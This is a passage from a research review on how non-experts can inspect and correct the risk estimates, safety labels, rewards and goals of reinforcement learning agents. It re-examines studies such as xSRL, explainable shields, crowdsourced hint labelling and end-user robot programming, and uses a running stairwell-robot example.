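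The most useful result for editing is that the agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking enemies. This was an error, since the agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Like the false alarms that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, the error came from training. The agent sometimes hit friendly units when it acted at random, and its Q-values still reflected the penalties for those accidents.

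Eight participants pointed out this error, and all eight had seen reward bars. Someone who watched only the agent's behaviour would probably have missed it, because the behaviour looked fine. Still, only about one in eight of those who saw the bars pointed it out, even though they had up to two hours with a game that the researchers had deliberately kept simple. The researchers did not ask them to correct the values, so the study does not show whether they would have chosen better ones.

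Saliency maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, since people found some decisions easy without help.

### Adding risk values to a map of behaviour

The researchers split the game agent's single reward into parts. Shefin and colleagues instead displayed risk separately from reward, which is closer to what the caretaker needs. Their xSRL system starts with a graph that summarises how an agent behaves. An algorithm groups similar states into nodes and labels each node in English, using descriptions that a user supplies. Arrows between the nodes show the agent's actions and how often each leads to the next node. xSRL then adds each node's average task value and risk value to the graph. If the agent has a separate safety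 policy, the system also marks each action as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy usually chooses it.

For the stairwell robot, such a graph might have a node labelled "at the fork" with a risk of 0.02, and an arrow labelled "enter passage, task decision".

Shefin and colleagues divided 270 people into nine groups of 30. Some were second-year students, and the rest came from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each group saw one of three displays: Q-values alone for selected states, the graph alone, or the graph with values and decision labels. Each group's agent also used one of three safety methods. Two appeared earlier: the recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues, and the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, which trains for the task and for safety together. The third, AdvExRL, trains a safety policy to behave as differently as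 possible from a policy that seeks out danger.

Participants watched videos of an agent steering past obstacles towards a goal, including runs in which the researchers interfered with its actions. They then answered questions about one agent with a safety mechanism and one without. They had to say what each agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Participants earned $1.50, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

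| Display | Correct answers, agents without a safety mechanism | Correct answers, agents with one |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values alone | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| Graph alone | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| Graph with values and labels | 60.37% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined display was the most effective, but their figures show a gain only for agents with a safety mechanism. Adding values and labels to the graph gained 3.7 percentage points for those agents, while adding values gained nothing for agents without one. The percentages are consistent with 270 answers each (three from each of 90 people), so the gain would be 10 answers. The paper reports no significance test with these averages. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would also be about 3.7 points, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger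 because each person gave three answers.

The gain also seems to come from only one of the three safety methods, the recovery policy. The paper lists 40.2% accuracy for people who saw the graph alone with that method, but this figure cannot be right if the overall average is 73.7%. The other two groups scored 80% and 73.3%, so the third must have scored about 67.8%. With that correction, people who also saw the values and labels gave ten more correct answers for the recovery policy, one more for AdvExRL, and one fewer for the jointly trained agent.

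Some of that gain may come from the labels. One of the three questions was why the agent acted as it did, and the label "safety decision" nearly gives the answer. For agents without a safety mechanism, which had no labels, the combined display did no better than the plain graph.

The advantage of the graph over bare numbers is more convincing. For agents without a safety mechanism, the difference was 33 answers, or nearly three standard errors on the same assumption. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large experiment on teams of people and computer agents, offers somewhat similar evidence. It compared several kinds of explanation and reported benefits from counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened under other conditions, and shortcomings in confidence scores. Like a bare risk estimate, a confidence score is a single number given without reasons, though the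 two are not the same.

Everyone in the xSRL study saw both the videos and some form of display, so the results allow a comparison between displays but don't show whether any display improved on the videos alone. The paper also doesn't report what score guessing would produce. If one question had two possible answers and the other two had three each, guessing would score 39%, and the 48.14% for the values-only display would look rather poor.

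### Which agent looks safer

Shefin and colleagues also showed participants two agents, one with a safety mechanism and one without, and asked which was safer. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

| Safety method | Q-values alone | Graph alone | Graph with values and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83.33% | 70% |
| Recovery policy | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
| Joint training | 76.67% | 80% | 83.33% |

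Only 12 of the 30 people shown values alone identified the AdvExRL agent as the safer one, although it held up best of the three methods in simulated tests. The same group had correctly answered 74.44% of the earlier questions about that agent, the highest score for values alone. Evidently people can understand a display well enough to explain an action and still misjudge which agent to trust.

The choice of states may have contributed. For the display of values alone, the researchers selected the states with the highest estimated risk, so participants saw a careful agent only when its risk estimates were highest. The agent with the recovery policy had lower risk estimates, and 93.33% of people recognised it as safer than the one without it. Participants may simply have favoured low numbers, but the researchers did not test this.

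Adding values to the graph did not help here either. Averaged over the three methods, 84% of people chose correctly with the graph alone and 81% with the values and labels added. People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The reported share with high confidence was 52.6% in the group that was right only 40% of the time, but below 50% in three groups where at least 80% chose correctly.

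### How closely the display matches the agent

A person who trusts a display also needs it to match the agent. Shefin and colleagues measured how well their graphs matched the agents by simulating about 2,000 steps for each of five test cases. The graph correctly predicted 63.4% of actions for an undisturbed agent without a safety mechanism, and between 31.7% and 34.25% for the three agents with safety mechanisms.

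They measured the error in the risk values with a normalised root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between displayed and actual values, divided by the scale of the values. The paper's introduction claims a risk error of less than 33.5%, but only AdvExRL meets this, with an error of 33.2%. The jointly trained agent had the highest error, at 62.8%. The task values were more accurate, with errors between 25.6% and 39.2%.

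Some error is unavoidable when one node represents many states. Suppose a node called "near the stairs" covers nine positions with a risk of 0.01 each and one beside the top stair with a risk of 0.20. The graph shows the average, 0.029, which is well below the shield's limit of 0.08, so a caretaker would not see that one position is dangerous.

A perfect match would prove only that the display reproduces the critic's estimates, even if they are wrong. For the stairwell robot, the display would show the critic's incorrect risk estimate of 0.02.

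xSRL can train its risk critic for any fixed policy after the agent has finished learning. An agent without a shield never uses that critic to choose an action, so if a caretaker could change the displayed risk from 0.02 to 0.20, the agent would behave as before. Once developers add the shield, which does use the critic, the same edit could block the action. An interface that lets people edit values therefore has to show them which values the agent acts on.

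### Explaining a shield with small trees

A caretaker might want to know why the shield blocked an action more than the exact risk. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with decision trees, which lead the reader through a series of yes-or-no tests to a conclusion. They calculate risk from a model of the environment the designer supplies, so the agent does not learn the risk from experience.

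The risk of an action a in state s over the next h steps is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and P gives the probability of reaching it. The last term is the lowest accident probability that any policy could achieve from there. This differs from Q_risk, which assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy. If the stairwell robot could still turn back before the stairs after its first move into the passage, that move would have a risk of 0 under this formula. An accurate critic would give the same move 0.20 for a policy that always carries on. Both numbers are correct, but a display that calls them both "risk" without explanation would make mistakes more likely.

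The system then explains itself on three levels. Rieder and colleagues give the example of a car 4 metres from an obstacle:

- The first tree classifies the state. "Safe" means that every action is within the risk limit, "critical" that only some are, "dangerous" that none is, and "unsafe" that an accident has already happened. At 4 metres the car is in a critical state, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
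- The second tree shows which actions the shield allows. Below 5 metres the car may only brake.
- The third tree shows what could follow a forbidden action. If the car keeps its speed, it will hit the obstacle within two further steps even if it then brakes.

When the outcome is uncertain, the third tree lists the most probable accidents until their combined probability exceeds the limit. In a game where an agent crosses slippery ice, the limit was 0.075 and the tree showed paths into holes with a total probability of 0.08.

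Splitting the explanation keeps each tree small. In the most complex of four motorway simulations, the shield was a table of 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged about 45. In some of the simpler simulations, the single tree was already so small that splitting it gained little.

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in the tree. They did not test the trees with people, and they name a user study as future work. Participants were overloaded in Anderson and colleagues' study, which gives some reason to expect smaller displays to help, but a tree with 57 nodes could still be hard to follow for someone who has never used one. How easy a tree is to understand also depends heavily on the tests inside it. "Distance to the obstacle" is easy to understand, but in this system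 a designer may have to define such a quantity by hand.

Calculating the risk from a model would also change what the caretaker edits. They would correct the probability of falling, and the software would recalculate every risk that depends on it. Computing the shield took between 0.1 and 50 seconds for the motorway simulations. Training on data from a replay buffer would not undo the caretaker's edit, but a mistake in their probability would affect just as many risks as a correction.

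### When a number takes over from judgement

Displays can also affect what people tell an agent. A system that trains a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour has to assume something about how they choose. The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each clip. An alternative is that they compare regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

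regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V* is the value of acting optimally from a state, and Q* is the value of taking action a in that state and acting optimally afterwards.

Suppose the caretaker watches two clips, one of the short route and one of the long route. Both start at the fork and last two moves, and neither includes a fall. Each clip contains two step penalties, so both partial returns are −2, and the caretaker can't use them to choose between the clips. At the true risk, however, the regret is 6 for the short route and 0 for the long one.

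In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether showing people the partial return or regret of clips from a game would change their preferences between the clips. Participants first learned the game's rules and rewards: a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared 35 to 50 pairs of clips. One group of 39 saw each clip's partial return and another group of 43 saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the numbers. A control group of 42 saw neither number.

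Both groups' answers shifted significantly towards the number they had seen (p < 0.01). Reward functions learned from these answers, using the matching assumption about how people choose, generally led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's answers.

Training had a similar effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate either partial return or regret, with 10 people in each group, and their preferences moved significantly towards the one they had learned. The effect carried over to clips from another game for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating. The control group's preferences were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for a shift.

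The wording of the question also mattered, though less. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards choosing by partial return (p < 0.05), while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, one question significantly encouraged a different way of choosing from the one the researchers intended. Each of these groups had only 9 or 10 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

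Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward those preferences reflect. These are easy to keep separate in their game because they taught everyone the true reward and calculated the displayed numbers from it, so people who followed the numbers were applying the rules they had just learned.

The stairwell robot has no such source of truth. If it calculated regret from its own mistaken fall-risk estimate of 0.02, the short route would look best, with a regret of 0 against 3 for the long route. A caretaker who followed the display would prefer the short route, and the learning algorithm would treat that preference as independent human evidence for the route, even though it came from the robot's own estimate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test incorrect numbers, so we can't infer from their results how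 many people would resist one.

A displayed number is more likely to help people judge an agent when they can check it against something they know. A caretaker who has seen people fall on the stairs can dispute a risk of 0.02. Few people could dispute a regret of 3 from experience, because it depends on the value of every route the robot might have taken. The eight people who found the exaggerated penalties in the strategy game could compare the bars with the many moves they had watched in which the agent did not harm its own side.

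It probably also matters whether people make a judgement before or after they see the estimates. Anderson and colleagues asked participants for a prediction before showing them any explanation, so each had committed to a view before the bars appeared, whereas participants in the preference experiment saw the clips and the numbers together. An experiment could separate the two effects of a display by asking people to estimate a risk, showing them a figure that is wrong by a known amount, and measuring how far their second estimate moves towards it.

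## Can non-experts correct an agent's judgement of what is safe?

A caretaker might see the stairwell robot's fall risk of 0.02, know that it is far too low, and still not know what to put in its place. To test how well people correct such estimates, researchers would have to show them an agent's learned risk estimates, let them change the estimates, and measure how the agent behaves afterwards. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of such a change. Participants in the study by Shefin and colleagues saw risk values but could not change them. In most other work, people label actions, write rules or give feedback instead.

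### Repairing a video-game character

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the closest experiment, in which 13 people were asked to repair an agent that played a clone of Super Mario Bros. Eight participants had a background in computer science, three in design and two in the humanities. None was an expert in reinforcement learning, and all had played the game before.

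Participants could pause the game at any frame and ask why the character did or didn't take an action. The system answered with a template sentence that stated the action, how safe it was, the goal and two relevant features of the situation. Participants could change parts of the sentence through drop-down menus and submit the edited sentence as a correction.

The safety wording came from probabilities that the agent had learned by exploring. The system labelled an action "Dangerous" if it was more likely than not to lead to a state with a negative reward, and "Safe" otherwise. A second scale put probabilities into words, from "impossible" for 0.10 or less to "certain" above 0.90. The stairwell robot's estimate of 0.02 would make a fall "impossible", the true risk of 0.20 would make it "almost certainly not", and both would count as "Safe". Words may be easier to read than numbers, but a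 caretaker using this display could easily miss a tenfold error.

The display did expose larger errors. One of the three faults participants had to fix made the character run into enemies when coins were above it, and the explanation described running right as certainly safe. Anyone who had just watched the character die could see that this was wrong.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that users can correct the safety information by changing its value manually. However, the repair algorithm they describe takes only the features, the goal and the suggested action as input. It builds a small practice environment from the features, makes the character begin with the suggested action, and rewards it only for reaching the goal. After three successes, the algorithm computes a new policy and new values, and applies them in every state that matches the features. They do not describe any step that uses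 a change from "Safe" to "Dangerous", so the results show how well people repaired behaviour but are little evidence of how well they corrected risk.

Twelve of the 13 participants got the character to the end of the level. They took 24.67 minutes on average to fix the three faults, and each repair took the computer about 5 to 30 seconds. Only eight could make every change they wanted. When asked which part of the comparisons between actions was most useful, participants named the information about danger in about one in six answers.

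Nobody in the study attempted the repairs without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. The study also did not measure whether the repairs caused new mistakes elsewhere, although Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that contradictory fixes to similar states can produce unwanted behaviour.

The researchers also tried to remove the faults by changing the reward and training eight new agents, each of which took three to seven hours to train. All eight still ran into enemies under coins, although six no longer had the other two faults. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi believe that wrong transition probabilities caused the remaining fault, and that a badly specified reward caused the other two. If they are right, this is a practical example of a risk error that changing the reward did not fix.

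### Judging actions one at a time

The Super Mario experiment combined finding the fault, judging the danger and proposing a better action. In *Let's Keep It Safe*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) studied the judgement of safety by itself. Participants wrote constraints, which tell an agent which actions it may take in which situations, without seeing any learned estimates. The researchers then checked how many of the permitted actions were safe.

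Riddle Books is an online game that teaches children in the third to fifth grades to draw diagrams of maths word problems. Education experts had written about 100 hints, each for a child stuck on a particular diagram, and the developers planned to let a reinforcement learning agent learn which hints helped most. An agent that could show any hint in any situation could tell a child something false, but an early trial that showed each hint only in its original situation gave poor results. The game had about 540 situations, so someone had to decide which of the roughly 54,000 pairings of hint and situation were acceptable.

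Mandel and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a child's diagram and a hint, and answered yes or no to whether the hint applied. In one example, the hint was to add a block that the child had already drawn, so it did not apply. The researchers cared most about precision, the share of "yes" answers that were correct, because a wrong "yes" lets the agent mislead a child, while a wrong "no" only takes away one of the agent's options.

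The baseline version began with a three-question tutorial and included one test question per task, which paired a hint with the situation it was written for. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who answered no. The test question requires no work from the experts, but a worker who answers yes to every question will pass it.

Three variants changed how workers were trained or checked. In the first, all but one of the questions in a worker's first task were tutorial questions with explained answers. The second replaced those tutorial questions with test questions. The third added decoys, which were fake hints that could never be right, so a worker who said yes to everything would fail them. One decoy was a message congratulating the worker on nearly finishing the task.

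In the next experiment, the researchers kept the decoys and added ways to make workers think harder. The most successful one required workers to explain each "yes", but not a "no", in at least eight written words. A third experiment compared this with asking workers to explain every answer.

| Experiment | Version of the task | "Yes" labels kept | Workers who gave them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
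| 1 | Baseline | 37 | 5 | 27% |
| 1 | More tutorials | 28 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | Decoys | 9 | 6 | 61% |
| 2 | Decoys | 23 | 14 | 30% |
| 2 | Decoys, explain each "yes" | 15 | 9 | 87% |
| 3 | Decoys, explain each "yes" | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 3 | Decoys, explain every answer | 37 | 17 | 45% |

Giving workers nearly three times as much training made no difference. Mandel and colleagues suggest that workers who saw so many answered questions may have thought the whole task was practice, or that some workers can't be trained for it.

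The evidence for decoys is weaker than the jump from 27% to 61% suggests. No whole number of correct labels out of nine gives 61%. The reported p-values (0.047 against the baseline and 0.042 against more tutorials) fit six correct labels, or 67%. If the judge had marked one of those six incorrect, the first p-value would have been about 0.13. When the researchers repeated the decoy condition, precision was 30%, and in a fourth experiment it was 24%. Both are close to the original baseline, which had no decoys. Luck probably explains much of the first result, although the quality of the workers may also have changed between experiments.

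Asking for an explanation of each "yes" has better support because precision was high in two separate experiments, although the samples were small. Thirteen correct labels out of 15 are compatible with a true precision of about 60% to 98%, and eight out of 11 with about 39% to 94%. These ranges are probably too narrow because they treat every label as independent, when one worker can supply several. The difference from asking for an explanation of every answer was not significant (p = 0.12), even though Mandel and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach.

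Requiring an explanation only for "yes" answers changed how often workers approved hints, as intended. They approved 10.3% of hints under this rule and 32.5% when every answer needed an explanation. The rule made "no" the easier answer for careless workers and gave careful workers a reason to reconsider before saying yes, but the experiment can't separate these two effects. It also doesn't show how many good hints the workers rejected, because nobody checked the "no" answers.

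Mandel himself judged which "yes" answers were correct, without seeing which version of the task had produced them. There was no second judge, so we don't know how far two people would agree. The researchers also do not report what share of all combinations was safe. Approving hints at random would give a precision equal to that share, so we can't tell whether the 27% at baseline was better than guessing.

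Mandel and colleagues consider even their best labels unready for direct use and suggest that experts confirm them first. At 87% precision, about one in eight approvals would be wrong. Whether an agent should act on such a label depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

### Writing rules without programming

Labelling 54,000 combinations one by one would take a crowd a long time, so Mandel and colleagues built a second interface in which a worker sees one hint and writes a rule for where it applies. The rule begins "The action applies to", and the worker chooses from a menu of all states, no states, or a state that meets a condition. Workers build the condition from further menus. For Riddle Books, the researchers wrote eight basic tests, such as whether the larger value in the child's diagram is a bracket.

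Conditions that mix "and" with "or" need brackets, which confuse many people who don't program. Suppose a caretaker wants to allow the stairwell passage if the gate is closed and the floor is dry, or if a guard is present and the lights are on. Reading the rule from left to right without brackets would require the lights to be on even when the gate is closed and the floor is dry. The interface adds brackets automatically and occasionally asks whether the next condition belongs inside or outside the last pair. Mandel and colleagues prove that workers can express any logical combination of the basic tests this way, up to a length limit.

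The proof does not help when the menus lack the right test. *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2020), a longer, peer-reviewed version of the work, mentions numerous situations in Riddle Books that no rule could describe exactly, for instance because the placement of a bar mattered. An expert has to design the tests in advance, so non-experts can draw only the distinctions that the expert thought of.

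A button shows workers one situation that their rule includes and one that it excludes, so they can revise the rule before submitting it. These examples illustrate what the rule covers, but not how the agent would behave under it. The researchers discarded the work of people whose rules left out the situation the hint was written for. Like the baseline test question, this check would not catch a rule that allowed the hint everywhere.

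In the fourth experiment, the two interfaces cost almost the same, at $108.60 for rules and $108.81 for case-by-case labelling with decoys. Rules produced 1,246 "yes" labels and case-by-case labelling produced 269. Mandel checked a random sample of about 100 from each. Precision was 41% for rules and 24% for case-by-case labelling (p = 0.02).

If the samples are representative, workers using rules approved about 510 combinations correctly, at 21 cents each, while workers judging individual cases approved about 65 correctly, at roughly $1.70 each. But workers using rules also wrongly approved about 735 combinations, compared with about 204 for those judging cases. An agent that acted on these labels without further checks would therefore have far more unsafe options under the rules, even though the rules had higher precision.

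The p-value probably also overstates the evidence. Only seven workers wrote the rules that passed the check, and the task limits allowed them at most 77 rules between them. One bad rule can produce dozens of wrong labels, so the 102 labels that Mandel checked were not independent. Workers also chose which task to take. The case-by-case tasks were taken in little more than an hour and the rule-writing tasks in about 22 hours, which suggests that people willing to write rules were a select group.

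The comparison also tested rules only against decoys, leaving out the best case-by-case method, which required workers to explain each "yes". Workers using that method had reached 87% and 73% precision in the earlier experiments, well above the 41% for rules. A fair test would give both interfaces the same budget and require explanations in both. Mandel and colleagues recommend using rules for simple cases and individual judgements for cases that the rules cannot describe.

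The researchers were unsure why the decoy condition did so badly this time. Their 2019 paper suggests a possible influx of automated accounts on Mechanical Turk, even though they had tightened their entry requirements to keep such accounts out.

### Looking several moves ahead

A person can judge from a hint alone whether it would mislead a child, but some dangers appear only later. The stairwell robot's first move into the passage is harmless in itself, but its next move takes it past the stairs. Someone who labels the first move "safe" may mean only that nothing bad happens immediately. An agent that relies on that label without knowing what follows could enter a situation with no safe way out.

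Mandel and colleagues used a game called CarefulCar to test how people interpret the question. After playing three levels, 299 crowdworkers judged, for each of eight situations, whether a car could safely move in a given direction. Hitting a roadblock destroyed the car, one-way roads carried it along without letting it turn, and patches of ice sent it in a random direction. The ranges below cover three groups with different incentives.

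| The proposed move | Share who called it safe |
|---|---|
| Away from the goal, with no roadblocks nearby | 91–94% |
| Straight into a roadblock | 2–5% |
| Onto a one-way road that ends at a roadblock | 1–2% |
| Onto a one-way road to a square where every exit hits a roadblock | 3–6% |
| To a square with one open exit, which leads to safety | 90–93% |
| To a square with one open exit, which leads to a square where every exit hits a roadblock | 40–51% |
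| Onto ice, with a 25% chance of a crash | 25–39% |
| Onto a series of ice patches, with a 1.2% chance of a crash | 38–46% |

Almost nobody approved the moves that led to a certain crash one step later, so people clearly looked beyond the immediate result. Mandel and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers can make sound long-term judgements about harm and are inclined to do so. They therefore asked workers in the hint experiments to judge single actions rather than whole sequences.

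The sixth row is a reason for more caution. When there was one extra decision to consider, 40–51% of people approved a move that made a crash unavoidable. Only 40–45% of participants gave the long-term answer to all six questions that had a definite long-term answer. The map was small and everything relevant was on the screen, whereas a caretaker would have to remember the layout of a building.

The last two rows matter most for risk estimates. A crash was about 20 times more likely in one than in the other, but the share of people who called the move safe rose only from 25–39% at the higher risk to 38–46% at the lower. One group stood to lose 5 cents for each unsafe move they called safe and gain 1 cent for each safe one. If moves had counted as unsafe only when they led to a crash, calling a move safe would have made money on average whenever the risk was below one in six. Even so, only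 38% of that group called the move safe when the risk was 1.2%, and 25% did when it was 25%.

This caution may be reasonable, since people can refuse to call any avoidable risk "safe". But a yes-or-no answer is then a poor measure of the size of a risk. If 60% of caretakers call the stairwell passage unsafe, the true risk of falling could be 0.20 or 0.01, and an engineer who entered 0.60 as the risk estimate would be badly wrong. To correct a numerical estimate, people would need to be asked about frequency, such as how many of the next 100 crossings would end in a fall. CarefulCar did not ask for such estimates.

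### Stopping, steering and taking over

A person can also teach an agent about danger by intervening while it acts. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation (2025)* describes a method in which a person supervises an agent during training and takes over when it performs badly. The algorithm sets the target Q-value of the person's action to +1 and that of the agent's action to −1, and further updates spread these values to other recorded steps. The person changes stored values without seeing or choosing them. The −1 does not measure risk, because it is the same whether the person takes over because the agent is in danger or because it is merely ineffective.

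Stop-feedback can change a risk estimate just as an edit can, but the person only has to halt the agent when something looks dangerous and doesn't have to name a probability. Suppose the stairwell robot has recorded 50 crossings with one fall, and the system counts each stop by the caretaker as another crossing that ended in a fall. After three stops the estimated risk is 4 in 53, or 0.075. After four it is 5 in 54, or 0.093, and the shield starts to block the passage.

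The resulting estimate depends on the caretaker's habits as much as on the stairs. A nervous caretaker would stop the robot on every crossing, including the four in five that would have ended safely, and without the shield the estimate would climb towards 1. If the caretaker stops the robot late, the system may also attribute the danger to the harmless move after the stairs. When nobody stops the robot, the crossing may have looked safe, or nobody may have been watching.

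A directional correction adds information about what the robot should have done. Suppose the robot must learn how far to keep from the top stair, and the right distance is between 0 and 80 centimetres. The caretaker pushes it away when it passes at 20 centimetres, which rules out every smaller distance. It then passes at 60 centimetres and the caretaker does nothing, so the right distance is probably no more than 60. A push at 40 centimetres narrows the range to between 40 and 60.

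The robot learns a boundary from these pushes and could respect it without estimating the probability of a fall. This suits people who know where a robot shouldn't go but couldn't say how likely an accident is. The calculation assumes that people push the robot only for safety. If the caretaker moved the robot aside at 60 centimetres to let a visitor pass, the robot would learn too wide a margin.

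### Judging imagined behaviour

All these methods require the robot to approach the stairs. A system called ReQueST avoids this by learning a simulator from recordings of past behaviour. It generates short clips of imagined behaviour, chosen to be as informative as possible, and asks a person for feedback on them. It then trains a reward model on the feedback, uses the model to generate better clips, and repeats the process. The first experiments with ReQueST used programs in place of human users.

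Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that this loop is slow to compute and keeps the person waiting for the next question. In their method, DROPJ, a user drives a car in the learned simulator for a few minutes with the arrow keys, deliberately visiting both dangerous and safe places. The system then cuts the drives into clips and shows them in pairs. Because all the clips exist before the questions begin, the user can answer all the questions in one sitting.

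For each pair, the user first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the system records it as the preferred clip. If both are safe, the user chooses the better one. Kazantzidis and colleagues use the term "justification" for the reason this adds to an ordinary preference. In their earlier work, people compared single actions while the agent was running and warned it when at least one was unsafe. That method changed the policy directly, whereas DROPJ trains a reward model.

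The justification determines how strongly a preference counts. In one suggested setting, a preference based on safety gets a label of 1 and a preference for any other reason gets 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training with a label of 0.75 pushes the two clips' scores apart only until the preferred clip scores about 1.1 points higher, while training with a label of 1 keeps pushing them apart. Ordinary preferences all have a label of 1, so this setting prioritizes safety by weakening the other preferences.

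Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that reward models trained this way put safe behaviour first. Each answer's effect on the model equals the gap between the model's prediction and the label. When the prediction is 0.5, favouring neither option, a safety answer has an effect of 0.5 and any other answer has an effect of 0.25. This gives each safety answer more weight, but three preferences for speed would still outweigh one for safety if they pushed the same scores in opposite directions. The mix of clips therefore matters, which is a good reason to ask the user to drive into dangerous situations.

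The simple version also discards some information. If both clips are unsafe, the system records a tie, even if one car touches the grass briefly and the other drives on it throughout. A more detailed version lets users choose a reason from a list. In a racing game with potholes and other cars, hitting a car could count more than hitting a pothole, which could count more than driving on grass. If several reasons apply, only the most serious one affects the label. Someone has to set the order and weights of the reasons beforehand.

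Unlike the first ReQueST experiments, these tests used real people. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that justifications can make the car significantly safer, or improve the kind of safety users prioritized, though the car may become slower or less safe in other ways. People gave feedback but did not edit the model's scores. The reward model also combines safety and speed in a single score, so users have no separate risk estimate for checking what the car has learned about potholes.

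Kazantzidis and colleagues note that the recordings used to train a simulator must include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. The stairwell robot's records contain almost no falls, so its simulator might always show it moving past the top stair without falling. A caretaker watching those clips would have no reason to call them unsafe.

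## Can non-experts correct an agent by setting rewards or goals?

A caretaker who can't quantify the risk of a robot falling may still know that they want the parcel delivered and the robot undamaged. They could state this as a goal, or say how many points each outcome is worth, and leave the robot to work out the route. Because a change to the reward also affects other routes, one good edit can correct many decisions. Most researchers have tested this by asking people to write new goals and rewards. They have rarely asked people to inspect and correct a reward that an agent had learned.

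### Specifying a whole task or only its goal

In the largest of these experiments, *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayalew, Wang and colleagues asked 409 people to program a simulated household robot by joining blocks on a screen. About a third had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience with reinforcement learning. Each person used one of four interfaces for three of ten tasks, such as taking coffee to someone in an unknown room.

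Two of the interfaces were standard. In sequential programming, users listed the robot's steps in order, and in trigger-action programming they wrote if-then rules. The other two used reinforcement learning. With the "full" interface, users specified the goals, the actions the robot could try and the features of the home that mattered. With the "goal-only" interface, they specified only the goals, and the software included every available state and action.

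In both interfaces, users gave each goal a low, medium or high priority, which the software turned into a reward of 1, 3 or 5. Ayalew and colleagues didn't ask for numerical rewards because they expected people to struggle with numbers, as even experts do.

| Interface | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Usability score (out of 100) | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72.35% | 6.17 | 67.89 | 4.12 |
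| Trigger-action | 67.89% | 10.24 | 68.94 | 4.31 |
| Goal-only | 59.93% | 2.84 | 61.56 | 4.05 |
| Full | 50.68% | 8.65 | 54.47 | 3.63 |

Ayalew and colleagues call the goal-only interface a viable alternative to the standard ones, which slightly overstates their results. Its users wrote much shorter programs, but they took about as long and were significantly less accurate than users of sequential programming (p = 0.010). The difference in accuracy from trigger-action programming, 8 percentage points, was not significant. The goal-only interface worked better than trigger-action programming when the robot had to find a toy that could be in any room, because users didn't have to specify what to do in each room.

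People were significantly less accurate with the full interface than with any of the others. Of those who got a program wrong with it, 49% had left out a state or action that the robot needed. The goal-only interface prevents this mistake, but 34% of the people who got a program wrong with that interface had listed each step as a goal instead of giving the final result.

Suppose someone wants a robot to deliver coffee and lists two goals of medium priority, "the robot is holding the coffee" and "the person has the coffee". If the robot earns 3 points at every step on which either is true, it earns as much by standing in the kitchen with the cup as by delivering it. Ayalew and colleagues report that mistakes often left the robot standing still. Giving delivery a higher priority would fix this example, but people found priorities difficult too. Failing to set a clear order was a common error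 with both interfaces in the one task that needed priorities.

Another 20% of those with incorrect goal-only programs had written a goal that made sense to them but not from the robot's position. The simulated robot could sense only the room it was in and had no memory, so after clearing the toys from a kitchen, it could confirm that it had finished only by going back to look.

Participants could watch a simulation of the robot following their program before they submitted it. Users of the goal-only interface still rated their confidence at 4.05 out of 5 on average, although four in ten of their programs were wrong. A caretaker who feels sure about a new goal may need more than a few test runs to find a fault in it.

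### Goals and numerical rewards compared

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger, and asked them to write a goal and a numerical reward that would produce each behaviour. Another 15 saw finished goals and rewards and predicted what the agent would do. Most participants had never taken an AI course, although five of the 15 who wrote goals and rewards had.

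People set a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the drop-off point". They set rewards by filling in a grid with a row or column for every fact and action. For example, a score of 50 where "the robot is holding the suitcase" meets "exit the task" gives the agent 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers then computed the agent's best behaviour under that grid and compared it with the video.

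They also ran two follow-ups. In the first, the videos showed when a fact became false. In the second, people scored facts alone, without actions, and saw only the suitcase task.

| Experiment | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study (15 people) | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Writing, clearer videos (5 people) | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Writing, scores for facts only (15 people) | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
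| Predicting behaviour (15 people) | 42 of 45 | 41 of 45 |

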